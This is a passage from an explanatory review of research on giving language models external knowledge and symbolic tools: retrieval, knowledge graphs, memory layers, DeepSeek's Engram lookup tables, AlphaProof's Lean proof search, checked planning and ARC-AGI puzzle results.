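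In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues at Google (2025) tried to deal with forgetting through the design of the network. They point out that a transformer's context changes with every token, while its weights stay fixed after training. Their design, Hope, adds parts that update at speeds in between, so that some can adapt quickly while others protect older knowledge. In versions with up to 1.3 billion parameters, Hope did better than comparable transformers on language tests and at finding facts in long texts.

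Both experiments used small models and short tests, and neither shows a model that learns from months of work and keeps what it knew before. Developers work around the problem by training new versions on old and new data together. This updates a model's general knowledge, but it doesn't let a model learn from its own mistakes while doing a particular job, which was Tworek's main concern about current methods.

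## Experiments that connect language models to outside knowledge and memory

Facts in a model's weights are hard to correct, so researchers have tried many ways of connecting LLMs to stores of knowledge that people maintain separately. More recently, they have also built a lookup memory into the network itself. These are the existing methods closest to the fusion of knowledge with LLMs that Krishna asked for.

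### The case for keeping facts outside the weights

People can read a database entry, see where it came from and change it without affecting other entries, but nobody can do this with a fact in a model's weights. Companies also have to delete some records and hide others from most of their staff, which is easy in a database and very hard in a trained network.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues showed in 2020 that replacing a model's source text can update its answers. Their paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave retrieval its usual name, RAG. They tested a model on 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With Wikipedia from 2016 as its source, the model correctly identified 70 percent of the 2016 office-holders. After the researchers switched to Wikipedia from 2018, it correctly identified 68 percent of the new ones without further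 training. When the year of the question didn't match the year of the source, accuracy was 12 percent or less.

Limited storage is another reason to connect models to outside knowledge. *KARLA* (2026), which describes a method for teaching a model to consult a knowledge base, cites a proof by Houliston and colleagues (2025) that the number of facts a model can hold in its weights depends on its size. Learning to query a database takes the same effort however large the database is, so a model that has learned to do this can recall any number of facts.

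All of this concerns storing and maintaining knowledge. It gives no reason to expect a model with a database to reason better than one without. The experiments therefore matter for AGI mainly if they show that the database improves more than recall, and that the improvement persists as models get better.

| Design | What the store holds | How the system finds an entry | Where the entry reaches the model |
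|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Passages of text | Similarity to the question | The context window |
| Knowledge graph | Facts as pairs of entities with a named relation | Following the relations | Usually the context window |
| Model trained to look facts up | Facts in a database | A query that the model writes mid-sentence | The text it is writing |
| Memory layer | Lists of numbers set by training | Similarity to the current token's representation | A layer inside the network |
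| Engram | Lists of numbers set by training | The last few tokens | Layers inside the network |

People can read and correct passages, graphs and databases, but the entries in a memory layer or in Engram are as unreadable as any other weights, so using them must be justified on other grounds.

### Retrieval, from question to answer

Suppose an employee asks how much notice the company must give to end the lease on its Leeds warehouse. Long before the question arrives, software has split the company's documents into passages of a few hundred words. A small neural network has turned each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the question comes in, the same network turns it into a vector, *q*, and the software compares this with the vector, *p*, of each passage:

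similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they have nothing in common. The software copies the five or ten best-matching texts into the context window, and the LLM writes its answer from them.

Every step can go wrong. Splitting the lease may separate the notice period from the sentence that names the building. The search may return an old version of the lease that is almost identical to the current one. The LLM may misinterpret the right passage or mix it with something learned in training.

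Some search failures result from using vectors. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Orion Weller and colleagues (2025) proved that for vectors of any given length, some combinations of passages can't be returned together as the top results for any question. They also wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like and asked questions such as who likes apples. Leading vector searches placed fewer than 20 percent of the correct passages among their first 100 results, while keyword search, an older method, did very well.

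Search also works poorly when a useful document doesn't resemble the question. In *BRIGHT* (2024), Hongjin Su and colleagues collected questions that are linked to useful documents by a shared principle, such as a programming problem that needs a theorem stated in quite different words. A search model that scored 59.0 on a standard leaderboard scored 18.3 on these questions. The same problem arises when nobody has yet noticed that two papers are connected, because the search would need that connection as its query.

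Retrieval can make a model's answers worse. In *Sufficient Context*, Hailey Joren and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemma passages that did not contain enough information to answer the question. The share of wrong answers rose from 10 percent with no passages to 66 percent, because the model declined to answer far less often. *Hallucination-Free?* (Varun Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. They gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without retrieval. Newer models may well do better, but the store still returns exactly what it holds and a statistical model still interprets it.

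### What retrieval adds as models improve

*Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* (Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a DeepMind system with retrieval built into the network. RETRO divided its text into chunks of 64 tokens, found similar chunks in a database of 2 trillion tokens, and fed them into extra attention layers partway through the network. With 7.5 billion parameters, it predicted a standard collection of text about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The benefit of retrieval was roughly constant for models of 150 million to 7 billion parameters.

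*On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Tobias Norlund and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the reduction in loss from retrieval came from tokens that appeared in both the test text and the retrieved text. The system was largely copying, so its lower loss is evidence of better recall but little evidence of better reasoning.

As models get larger, retrieval becomes less useful for common knowledge but remains useful for obscure facts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) asked models of many sizes questions about 14,000 subjects. Larger models knew much more about famous subjects but hardly more about obscure ones, and small models with retrieval beat far larger ones without it on the obscure questions. Retrieval also turned a right answer from GPT-3 into a wrong one on about a tenth of the questions. Even a better base model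 can't replace retrieval for yesterday's news or a private lease, because neither is in its training text.

Long context windows are a more direct alternative to retrieval, because a user can paste in whole documents instead of searching them. Zhuowan Li and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* Giving the model the full text improved results over retrieval by 7.6 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1 percent for GPT-4o. But the two methods produced identical answers to more than 60 percent of the questions, and retrieval cost much less. A company with billions of words of records still has to search them, because they don't fit in a context window.

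Systems that plan their own searches provide the best evidence that retrieval can do more than improve recall. *BrowseComp* (Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) contains 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but very hard to find on the web.

| OpenAI system | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o with web browsing | 1.9% |
| o1, a reasoning model without browsing | 9.9% |
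| Deep Research, trained to reason while browsing | 51.5% |

Web access barely helped a model that couldn't plan a search. OpenAI had trained Deep Research on this sort of task, so the last row somewhat overstates its ability. Even so, the results suggest that models that reason better gain more from retrieval. If outside knowledge merely made up for a model's weakness, we would expect weaker models to gain more. GPT-4o could search the same web, so the results also indicate that its shortfall came from the model and its training.

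### Knowledge graphs and two-step questions

A knowledge graph stores facts in a form that software can follow from one to the next. Suppose a user asks where the director of *Parasite* was born. Plain retrieval will probably find a passage about the film that names Bong Joon-ho. It may miss the passage about his childhood, because the question doesn't mention him. A graph holds the two facts as links:

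*Parasite* (2019 film) → director → Bong Joon-ho → place of birth → Daegu

An LLM or a smaller program first matches "*Parasite*" to the film rather than the organism, then identifies the relations in the question. A database query then follows the links and returns Daegu. This avoids the difficulty models have in combining two facts from their weights. The lookup is deterministic, as Krishna seems to want, but translating English into entities and relations still depends on a statistical model.

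The graph also has to contain both links. In *Knowledge Vault* (2014), Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google reported that 71 percent of the people in Freebase, a leading public graph of the time, had no recorded place of birth. Much knowledge is also hard to write down as a link between two entities, such as why a treaty failed or how to calm an angry customer.

Researchers began training language models on graphs before ChatGPT existed. In *ERNIE*, Zhengyan Zhang and colleagues (2019) added vectors representing each entity's position in the Wikidata graph to the model's representations of the words that named the entity. During training, they hid some of the matches between words and entities, and the model had to restore them. ERNIE scored 88.3 on a test of identifying how two entities in a sentence are related, compared with 84.9 for BERT, the model it was based on. Most of the gain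 disappeared when the researchers removed either the entity vectors or the matching task, so the graph was responsible. ERNIE scored about the same as BERT on general tests of language understanding.

In *ERNIE 3.0* (Yu Sun and colleagues, 2021), Baidu trained a model of 10 billion parameters on text and a large knowledge graph together. The training paired a fact from the graph with a sentence that expressed it, hid part of one or the other, and had the model predict the hidden part. ChatGPT and its rivals later gained much broader abilities by other means, chiefly reinforcement learning and training on more text.

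Most recent work leaves the model unchanged and uses a graph to choose what goes into its context window. In *From Local to Global* (2024), Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft had an LLM read about a million tokens of podcasts or news, extract the entities and relations, group them into clusters and summarise each cluster. On broad questions about a collection's main themes, an LLM judge preferred the resulting answers to those from plain retrieval in 72 to 83 percent of comparisons on comprehensiveness. Much of this advantage came from reading the whole collection, which does not require a graph. Against answers made by summarising the source texts directly, the graph-based answers won only 57 percent of comparisons on the podcasts and 64 percent on the news.

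Haoyu Han and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, found that graph-based methods tended to beat plain retrieval on questions that join several facts, while plain retrieval did better on questions about a single detail. This was partly because the extracted graphs contained only about two thirds of the correct answers in two of their test sets. Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, also found that several graph methods did much worse than plain retrieval on simple factual questions. Their own system, which keeps the original passages alongside the graph, improved on a leading vector search by 7 percent on questions that required joining facts.

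Other designs bring the facts closer to the model's internal workings. *KARLA* describes Microsoft's KBLaM, which converts each fact into vectors that the model's attention can read directly. The owner can change the facts without retraining the model. But the model has to attend to every fact in the knowledge base each time it answers, so a very large one takes a lot of computation.

### Training a model to look facts up

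*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a way to train a model to look up facts in a database, so that it doesn't use capacity to memorise them. Before pretraining, a program marks the facts in the text and copies them into the database. If the text says that Marie Curie was born in 1867, the loss leaves out the token "1867", so training doesn't reward memorising it. The model instead learns to write a request for the entity "Marie Curie" and the relation "birth year". When the model is in use, software detects the request, finds the closest match in the database and adds the value to the text, and the model continues from there.

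Models trained this way had lower loss than ordinary ones throughout training. Some of this improvement is automatic, because looking up a date makes it easier to predict. The network may also have more capacity for other things if it doesn't have to store rare facts, but the lower loss alone can't establish that. The closest-match search can return a fact about the wrong person. Still, developers can edit and delete the model's knowledge, which is useful even if its reasoning stays the same.

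### Memory layers

A memory layer replaces part of a transformer layer with a very large table of keys and values, all of them lists of numbers that training sets. The network turns its representation of the current token into a query, *q*, finds the few keys that match it best, and adds up their values, *v*, in proportion to how well each key matches:

output = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s_k v_k

The weights *s* add up to 1 and come from the products of *q* with the chosen keys. Because the layer uses only *k* entries, the table can grow very large with hardly any extra computation per token.

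Comparing each query with a million keys would still be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a faster method that builds each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys make 1,048,576 possible pairs, but the network needs only 2,048 comparisons to find the best ones. In the paper's experiments, a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer transformer without one and ran twice as fast.

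Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) updated the idea at Meta in *Memory Layers at Scale*. They compared memory layers with ordinary transformers and with mixture-of-experts models, which split much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The models in the table share a base of 373 million parameters and need nearly the same computation.

| | Total parameters | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Questions joining facts (HotpotQA) | Physical common sense (PIQA) |
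|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.37 billion | 17.7 | 10.1 | 67.5 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.83 billion | 19.9 | 12.5 | 68.9 |
| With memory layers | 1.43 billion | 28.1 | 13.3 | 71.2 |

Trivia scores improved by far the most, which suggests better recall. The gain didn't clearly shrink as models got larger, at least among small models. A simpler version of the memory layer added 8.6 points on trivia to a base model with 134 million parameters, 6.6 points at 373 million and 10 points at 720 million. With 128 billion parameters of memory, a 1.3-billion-parameter model came close on factual questions to Llama 7B, which had used ten times as much computation.

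Berges and colleagues also found that the advantage of memory layers shrank later in training, which suggests that memory mainly helps a model learn facts sooner. Performance fell when they replaced more than about three ordinary layers with memory layers, so storage can't replace all of a model's computation.

Memory layers may be more valuable for learning after training. Because each fact involves only a few table entries, a developer can update those and leave the rest alone. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught models new facts and then retested them on older questions. Scores on the older questions fell by 89 percent when they updated all the weights, but by only 11 percent when they updated just the memory entries most specific to the new facts. The models learned the new facts equally well either way. The narrower updates thus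 reduced the forgetting that makes lasting updates so difficult, but the test covered simple facts, not skills picked up over months of work.

### How Engram's lookup works

The most prominent recent design comes from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that transformers use computation to recognise fixed phrases. When a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales", its first layers represent "Wales" as a country, later layers represent it as part of a royal title, and the model does not represent Diana herself until around the sixth layer. A table could supply that result at once. Their module, Engram, looks up short runs of tokens, known as n-grams, in such a table.

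*Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) explains the procedure for a similar module from Alibaba, using the phrase "New York City" as an example. When the model reaches "City", the software takes the last two tokens, "York City", and the last three, "New York City". It applies eight versions of a fixed formula, called a hash, to each sequence. Each result is the number of a row in a table, so the two sequences give sixteen rows. Each row holds 128 numbers, so the model receives a vector of 2,048 numbers for that position.

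The table can't have a row for every phrase, because DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 99,000 distinct tokens even after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple", which allows nearly a quadrillion three-token sequences. Unrelated phrases therefore share rows. But two phrases that share a row under one version of the formula will rarely share rows under all eight, so each phrase's combined vector remains nearly unique.

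The looked-up vector is the same wherever the phrase appears, though its meaning may not be. "The Milky Way" is usually a galaxy and sometimes a chocolate bar. Engram therefore passes the vector through a gate:

gate = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

Here *h* is the model's representation of the text so far, *k* is a list of numbers computed from the looked-up vector, *d* is the length of *h* and *k*, "norm" puts both on a standard scale, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The gate is close to 1 when the vector fits the context, which lets most of the vector into the network, and it closes when the vector clashes with the context. Cheng and colleagues found that the gate opened at the ends of names and stock phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

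Because the row numbers depend only on the text, software can fetch the rows before the model uses them. The table can then be stored in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on scarce AI chips. Adding a 100-billion-parameter table this way slowed a model by less than 3 percent.

### Engram at equal size and computation

Adding parameters usually improves a model, so a fair test of Engram tables has to remove parameters elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues began with a mixture-of-experts model of 26.7 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active for each token. They cut the number of selectable experts in each layer from 72 to 55 and used the 5.7 billion freed parameters for Engram tables. Total size, active parameters and the 262 billion tokens of training text stayed the same. They also trained a version with a larger table, which has more parameters but does the same amount of computation.

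| Test | Experts only | Engram, same size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Mostly obscure facts (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Surprisingly, the memory improved reasoning more than it improved plain recall. Cheng and colleagues think the lookups free the early layers for other work. In support of this, they found that the representations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without the memory. The Engram model also scored higher at finding several items in a long text (97.0 against 84.2), even when the versions compared had the same pretraining loss.

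They then switched Engram off in the finished model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 percent of their former level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 percent. The model had never run without its table, so some of the drop may come from the disruption. But the large difference between the two kinds of test, together with the small gain on trivia at equal size, suggests that Engram changed where the model stored facts much more than how many it stored.

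The table couldn't replace computation either. In smaller experiments, the model did best when the table got 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are idle for any given token, and it did worse when the table got much more.

### Later tests of Engram and similar tables

Alibaba's Qwen team repeated the equal-size comparison in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) and got a less impressive result. Giving a quarter of the parameters to n-gram tables lowered the loss slightly, from 1.202 to 1.197. Test scores did not clearly change, going from 65.7 to 65.5 on hard reasoning tasks, 68.3 to 67.7 on exam questions, and 46.0 to 46.6 on mathematics. DeepSeek's reasoning gain therefore may not be general. The difference may be due to the amount of training. The Qwen team used 300 tokens per active parameter and DeepSeek about 69, and a network trained for longer may have learned the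 common phrases well enough without the tables.

The Qwen team saw broad gains when it added tables without removing experts. The reasoning score rose from 53.4 to 57.6 and the mathematics score from 32.5 to 37.3. Making the tables four times larger lowered the loss again, but the mathematics score fell to 35.3, while a Chinese exam score kept rising.

Extra parameters alone don't explain such gains. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) found that a table didn't help when the model used it to look up single tokens instead of phrases. In the same experiments, one model could use a table trained alongside another model, so some of this knowledge is portable. Larger stores of the same kind bring diminishing returns, however. In *Tensorizing Engram* (2026), adding more hash formulas improved the loss only modestly, while letting overlapping phrases share components helped more.

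Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, directly measured whether the benefit of adding a table shrinks as the main model grows. The experiments used a related module called Chorus, with models of 16 million to 349 million parameters trained on Polish text printed before 1918. Adding a table as large as the model made the smallest model as good as a plain model 1.34 times its size, but the largest only as good as one 1.16 times its size. Very large tables were a poor substitute for a bigger network. A 47-million-parameter model with about a billion parameters of tables predicted text less well than a plain model of 107 million.

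Kocur also found that the measured gain from the tables depends on how researchers choose the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Kocur searched for the best rate separately for models with and without tables, the gain fell by 34 to 54 percent. DeepSeek used identical training settings in its experiments on how to divide parameters, so those comparisons may overstate the benefit. Kocur's models are tiny and were trained on one unusual collection of text, and nobody knows whether the gain would also shrink in models a thousand times larger.

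Developers are using these tables anyway, because they take so little compute to run. DeepSeek added 196 billion parameters of Engram to a model whose main network has 552 billion, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes. Before later training, the model scored 42.3 on a test of short factual questions. The older V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and no Engram, scored 55.2, although the two scored nearly the same on a demanding set of exam questions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) had already attributed a similar gap between large and small models to the number of parameters. The models also differ in their training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate Engram's effect, but factual knowledge evidently still depends on model size even with a lookup table.

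Developers can also write to such a table after training. *User as Engram* (2026) inserted facts about individual users as new rows. Even fairly small models soon recalled a set of 16 inserted facts perfectly. Their scores on free-form questions about past conversations were much lower and kept rising as the main network grew, from 0.13 to 0.23, so using the facts in conversation also depended on the rest of the model.

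### Whether any of this is a new kind of integration

Krishna gave no test for what would count as fusing knowledge with an LLM, but *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) had offered one two years earlier. Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher who doubts that LLMs alone can reach AGI, still counts a system as an LLM if the LLM does most of the thinking and directs the other parts, even when those include a tool such as Wolfram Alpha. He counts a design as radically new if, for example, it trains the transformer and a large knowledge graph together.

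By this standard, retrieval and graph lookup are ordinary extensions of LLMs, because the LLM takes the results as input and determines how they are used. ERNIE 3.0, which Baidu built two years before Goertzel wrote, came close to his example of something new. This weakens the case that joint training with a graph will make the decisive difference, though a bigger or better attempt might go differently.

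Engram is harder to classify. It appeared after Krishna gave his estimate, and it adds a form of lookup that standard transformers lack. But the model learns Engram's table from the same text and by the same method as its other weights, and Cheng and colleagues trace the idea through several earlier n-gram designs. Engineers don't enter facts such as boiling points into the table, and readers can't check them there. Engram makes an LLM more efficient but doesn't supply the "hard knowledge" that Krishna described.

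Payel Das and colleagues at IBM Research (2024), in *Larimar*, attached a separate memory to an LLM. The system writes a new fact into this memory with a single calculation instead of further training, which made updates 8 to 10 times faster than rival methods at comparable accuracy. Larimar used small models. It shows that IBM had a working way to add facts well before its chief executive called the method unknown, though he presumably wants something that does more.

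In an interview with Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, an IBM Fellow and past president of the AAAI, argued for combining neural networks with explicit reasoning, so that a separate component could check whether a model's answer makes logical sense. She cited no experiment, but her proposal addresses a weakness that every design here shares. A model can retrieve the right boiling point from a database and still make a mistake in the calculation that uses it.

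## Experiments that combine language models with search, programs and proof checkers

Ordinary software doesn't make that kind of mistake. A calculator applies the same rule to every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody has entered before. Supporters of neuro-symbolic AI want to give AI systems the same exactness by combining neural networks with explicit rules and programs.

### The case for explicit rules

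In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely neural AI, trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which all end in 0. When the network received 1111, it tended to return 1110, because the last digit had been 0 in every example. A person who sees 0110 paired with 0110 and 1010 with 1010 concludes that the rule is to copy the input. The program line "output = input" works for every number, because a variable can stand for any value.

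Transformers can copy strings they have never seen, so they don't have this particular failure. Marcus thinks LLMs still fail in a similar way whenever a task differs too much from their training data. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he called for hybrid systems with large stores of abstract knowledge, explicit reasoning and internal models of the world.

Francesca Rossi has called for a logical checker, and she and her colleagues have also tested a system that combines two solvers. In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation in Constrained Environments* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), one solver reuses past experience, the other reasons explicitly, and a third component chooses between them. When finding routes across a grid, the system relied on explicit reasoning at first and used it less as it gained experience.

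François Chollet emphasizes reuse more. Once a system has a small program for reflecting a shape, it can use that program in larger ones. Finding the right program is hard because 100 possible operations can form 10 billion programs of five operations. Chollet proposes using a neural network to select the operations that look promising. If it narrows the choice to five at each step, only 3,125 programs remain.

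Marcus wants people to build some of the knowledge into the system, and Krishna seems to want the same, while Chollet wants the machine to discover its own programs. An experiment can therefore support using programs without supporting Krishna's remedy.

### How AlphaProof finds a proof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a neural network with a proof checker. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which mathematical statements and their proofs are written as code. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems it has already checked.

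Suppose the goal is to prove that the sum of two even numbers, *a* and *b*, is even. The network proposes a step, such as writing *a* as *r* + *r* and *b* as *s* + *s*. Lean carries out the step and returns a new goal, which is to find a whole number that gives *r* + *r* + *s* + *s* when added to itself. The network proposes *r* + *s*, and Lean confirms it by arithmetic, which completes the proof.

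If the network cites a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean rejects the step at once. A legal step that can't lead to a proof is a bigger problem. If the network had proposed *r* × *s*, Lean would have accepted the step and left the goal of proving that *r* + *r* + *s* + *s* equals *r* × *s* + *r* × *s*, which is usually false. Lean can't detect that this goal is unprovable, so AlphaProof needs another way to decide when to go back and try a different step.

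It keeps a tree of all the goals it has reached. For each goal, the network gives every candidate step a probability and estimates how much work remains. The search adapts a rule from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which in outline gives each step the priority

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q measures how well the step has turned out so far, P is the network's probability for it, N counts the visits to the goal, n counts the times the search has tried this step, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose two steps have turned out equally well after 100 visits to the goal, and c is 1. A step with a P of 0.5 and 60 tries gets a bonus of 0.08, while one with a P of 0.1 and 5 tries gets 0.17, so the search tries the second step next. When a step divides a goal into several, as in a proof by cases, AlphaProof has to prove them all.

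Each finished proof becomes training data. Reinforcement learning makes the system more likely to propose the steps in that proof and improves its estimates of how much work remains, which both help guide the next search. Because Lean checks the proofs, the system can keep training without human feedback for as long as it has problems to try.

Few problems had been written in Lean, so DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Different translations of the same problem brought the total to about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving them. For a very hard problem, the system also generated many variants, such as special cases, and trained on those before returning to the original.

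*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* says the proof checker completely eliminates hallucinations. That is true of the proof, but Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. The method also needs an exact checker, which exists for mathematics and much of programming but not for a medical diagnosis or a marketing plan.

### Checked plans and IBM's logical networks

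*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to planning. An LLM proposes a whole plan, and a program checks it against the rules of the task. If the plan breaks a rule, the program returns the error and the LLM tries again. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of problems in Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks in a given order. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, it solved 82 percent of them, and 70 percent of a set of delivery problems.

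The loop helped much less when the researchers disguised Blocksworld by giving its actions unrelated names. The logic was the same, but GPT-4 solved only about 10 percent of the problems even with feedback. The checker could reject bad plans, but GPT-4 still had to come up with a good one.

A better model then outperformed the loop on the same kinds of problem without using a checker. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones, but only about 24 percent of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. A checker is still useful because it guarantees that any plan it passes obeys the rules, which o1-preview alone could not do.

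IBM's logical neural networks build the rules into the network. Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, made each artificial neuron stand for part of a logical formula and compute with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the neuron for "A and B" computes

max(0, A + B − 1)

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the result is 0.7. Training can change how much each condition counts, and a person can still read the rule. Jiang, Gurajada and colleagues (2021) used such rules in *LNN-EL* to match names in short texts to database entries. On one set of questions, they beat the best earlier accuracy score by more than 4 percent, partly by combining the rules with the outputs of other systems. This method comes closer to Krishna's "deterministic piece" than most hybrids do, but the task is narrow and experts supplied the templates for the rules.

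### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad offers a rare comparison between a hybrid and systems that write ordinary language. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2, which joins a language model to a program that deduces geometric facts, solved a fourth. In 2025 two systems that write ordinary language, an advanced version of Gemini called Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model, each solved five.

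| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42, one point below gold | 35 of 42, the gold threshold |
| Form of the problems | Experts translated them into formal language | The original wording |
| Form of the answers | Formal steps, checked by software | Ordinary mathematical prose |
| Time | From seconds to about three days per problem | Within the contest's time limit |

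The 2025 results don't show that the proof checker was unnecessary, because the systems differed in other ways. The 2025 systems benefited from another year of progress, and AlphaProof's network, at about 3 billion parameters, was small for its time. The problems were also different, and how much computing power the 2025 systems used in parallel is not publicly known. Google gave Deep Think a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on approaching Olympiad questions. The line between hybrid and neural systems is also blurred, since both companies relied on reinforcement learning, which in mathematics often uses programs to score attempts.

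Aristotle, a system from the American start-up Harmonic, is a better comparison because it attempted the same year's problems. It searches for proofs in Lean but also plans them in ordinary language. It too reached gold-medal level, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). All three systems failed on the sixth problem, which was about covering a grid with tiles. AlphaProof's two failures in 2024 were also in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, so the type of problem seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of system.

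The 2025 result shows that an LLM can reach this standard without a proof checker at the time of answering, but it doesn't show that checkers add nothing. Olympiad officials had to read and mark Google's prose proofs, and former medallists had to do the same for OpenAI's, whereas Lean had already checked Aristotle's. That difference matters a great deal for a proof of hundreds of pages.

The two approaches have also been converging. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that the specialised AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved, in Lean, all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, an exam for North American undergraduates. Numina-Lean-Agent gives Claude Code, a general coding assistant, access to Lean. Less than 18 months after AlphaProof, a general LLM with Lean as a tool could do work that had needed a purpose-built network and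 search.

### ARC-AGI and the discovery of new rules

Lean's rules are the same in every problem, whereas Chollet's ARC-AGI tests whether a system can discover a rule it hasn't seen before. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) that a task in the first two versions shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every blue shape falls to the bottom, or that only the largest shape remains. No two tasks share a rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and a few pairs are too little data for ordinary training. The tasks require only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness.

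People find the original tasks easy. Two people who tried the private test set scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public practice tasks, scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power.

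Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. The organisation removed the kinds of task that brute-force search could solve and checked that at least two people could solve each remaining task within two attempts. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games. The late-2026 scores in the table come from ARC Prize.

| Version | An early score | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
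|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | 100% | 97.7% |

Most of the progress on the second version, and all of it on the third, came after Krishna gave his estimate. The LessWrong discussion *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* had suggested that many ARC-AGI-2 tasks might have several legitimate answers, since on some tasks only two to five of nine people found the intended one. Scores above 90 percent make this less likely, because no solver could consistently guess which answer the designers intended.

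### What the leading grid-puzzle entries combined

An early success used the same generate-and-check idea as AlphaProof. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each task, ran them on the example pairs, and kept those that reproduced the examples. This raised GPT-4o's score to about 50 percent on public tasks. Checking helps so much here because it can pick out the rare programs that work. If one program in 1,000 is correct and the attempts are independent, 8,000 attempts will include at least one correct program 99.97 percent of the time.

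*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes later entries that changed this approach. Jeremy Berman had also used a model to write and improve Python programs, but then switched to plain English instructions, which the model applied to the grids itself. With Grok 4, the English version scored 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Eric Pang kept a library of programs that had worked on earlier tasks, the kind of reuse Chollet values, and scored 77.1 and 26.0 percent. Since the two did about equally well, the loop of proposing, testing and revising seems to have mattered more than the use of formal code.

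Another entry, the Tiny Recursive Model, had no explicit program. It is a network of only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. It reached 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize gave it the top paper award for 2025.

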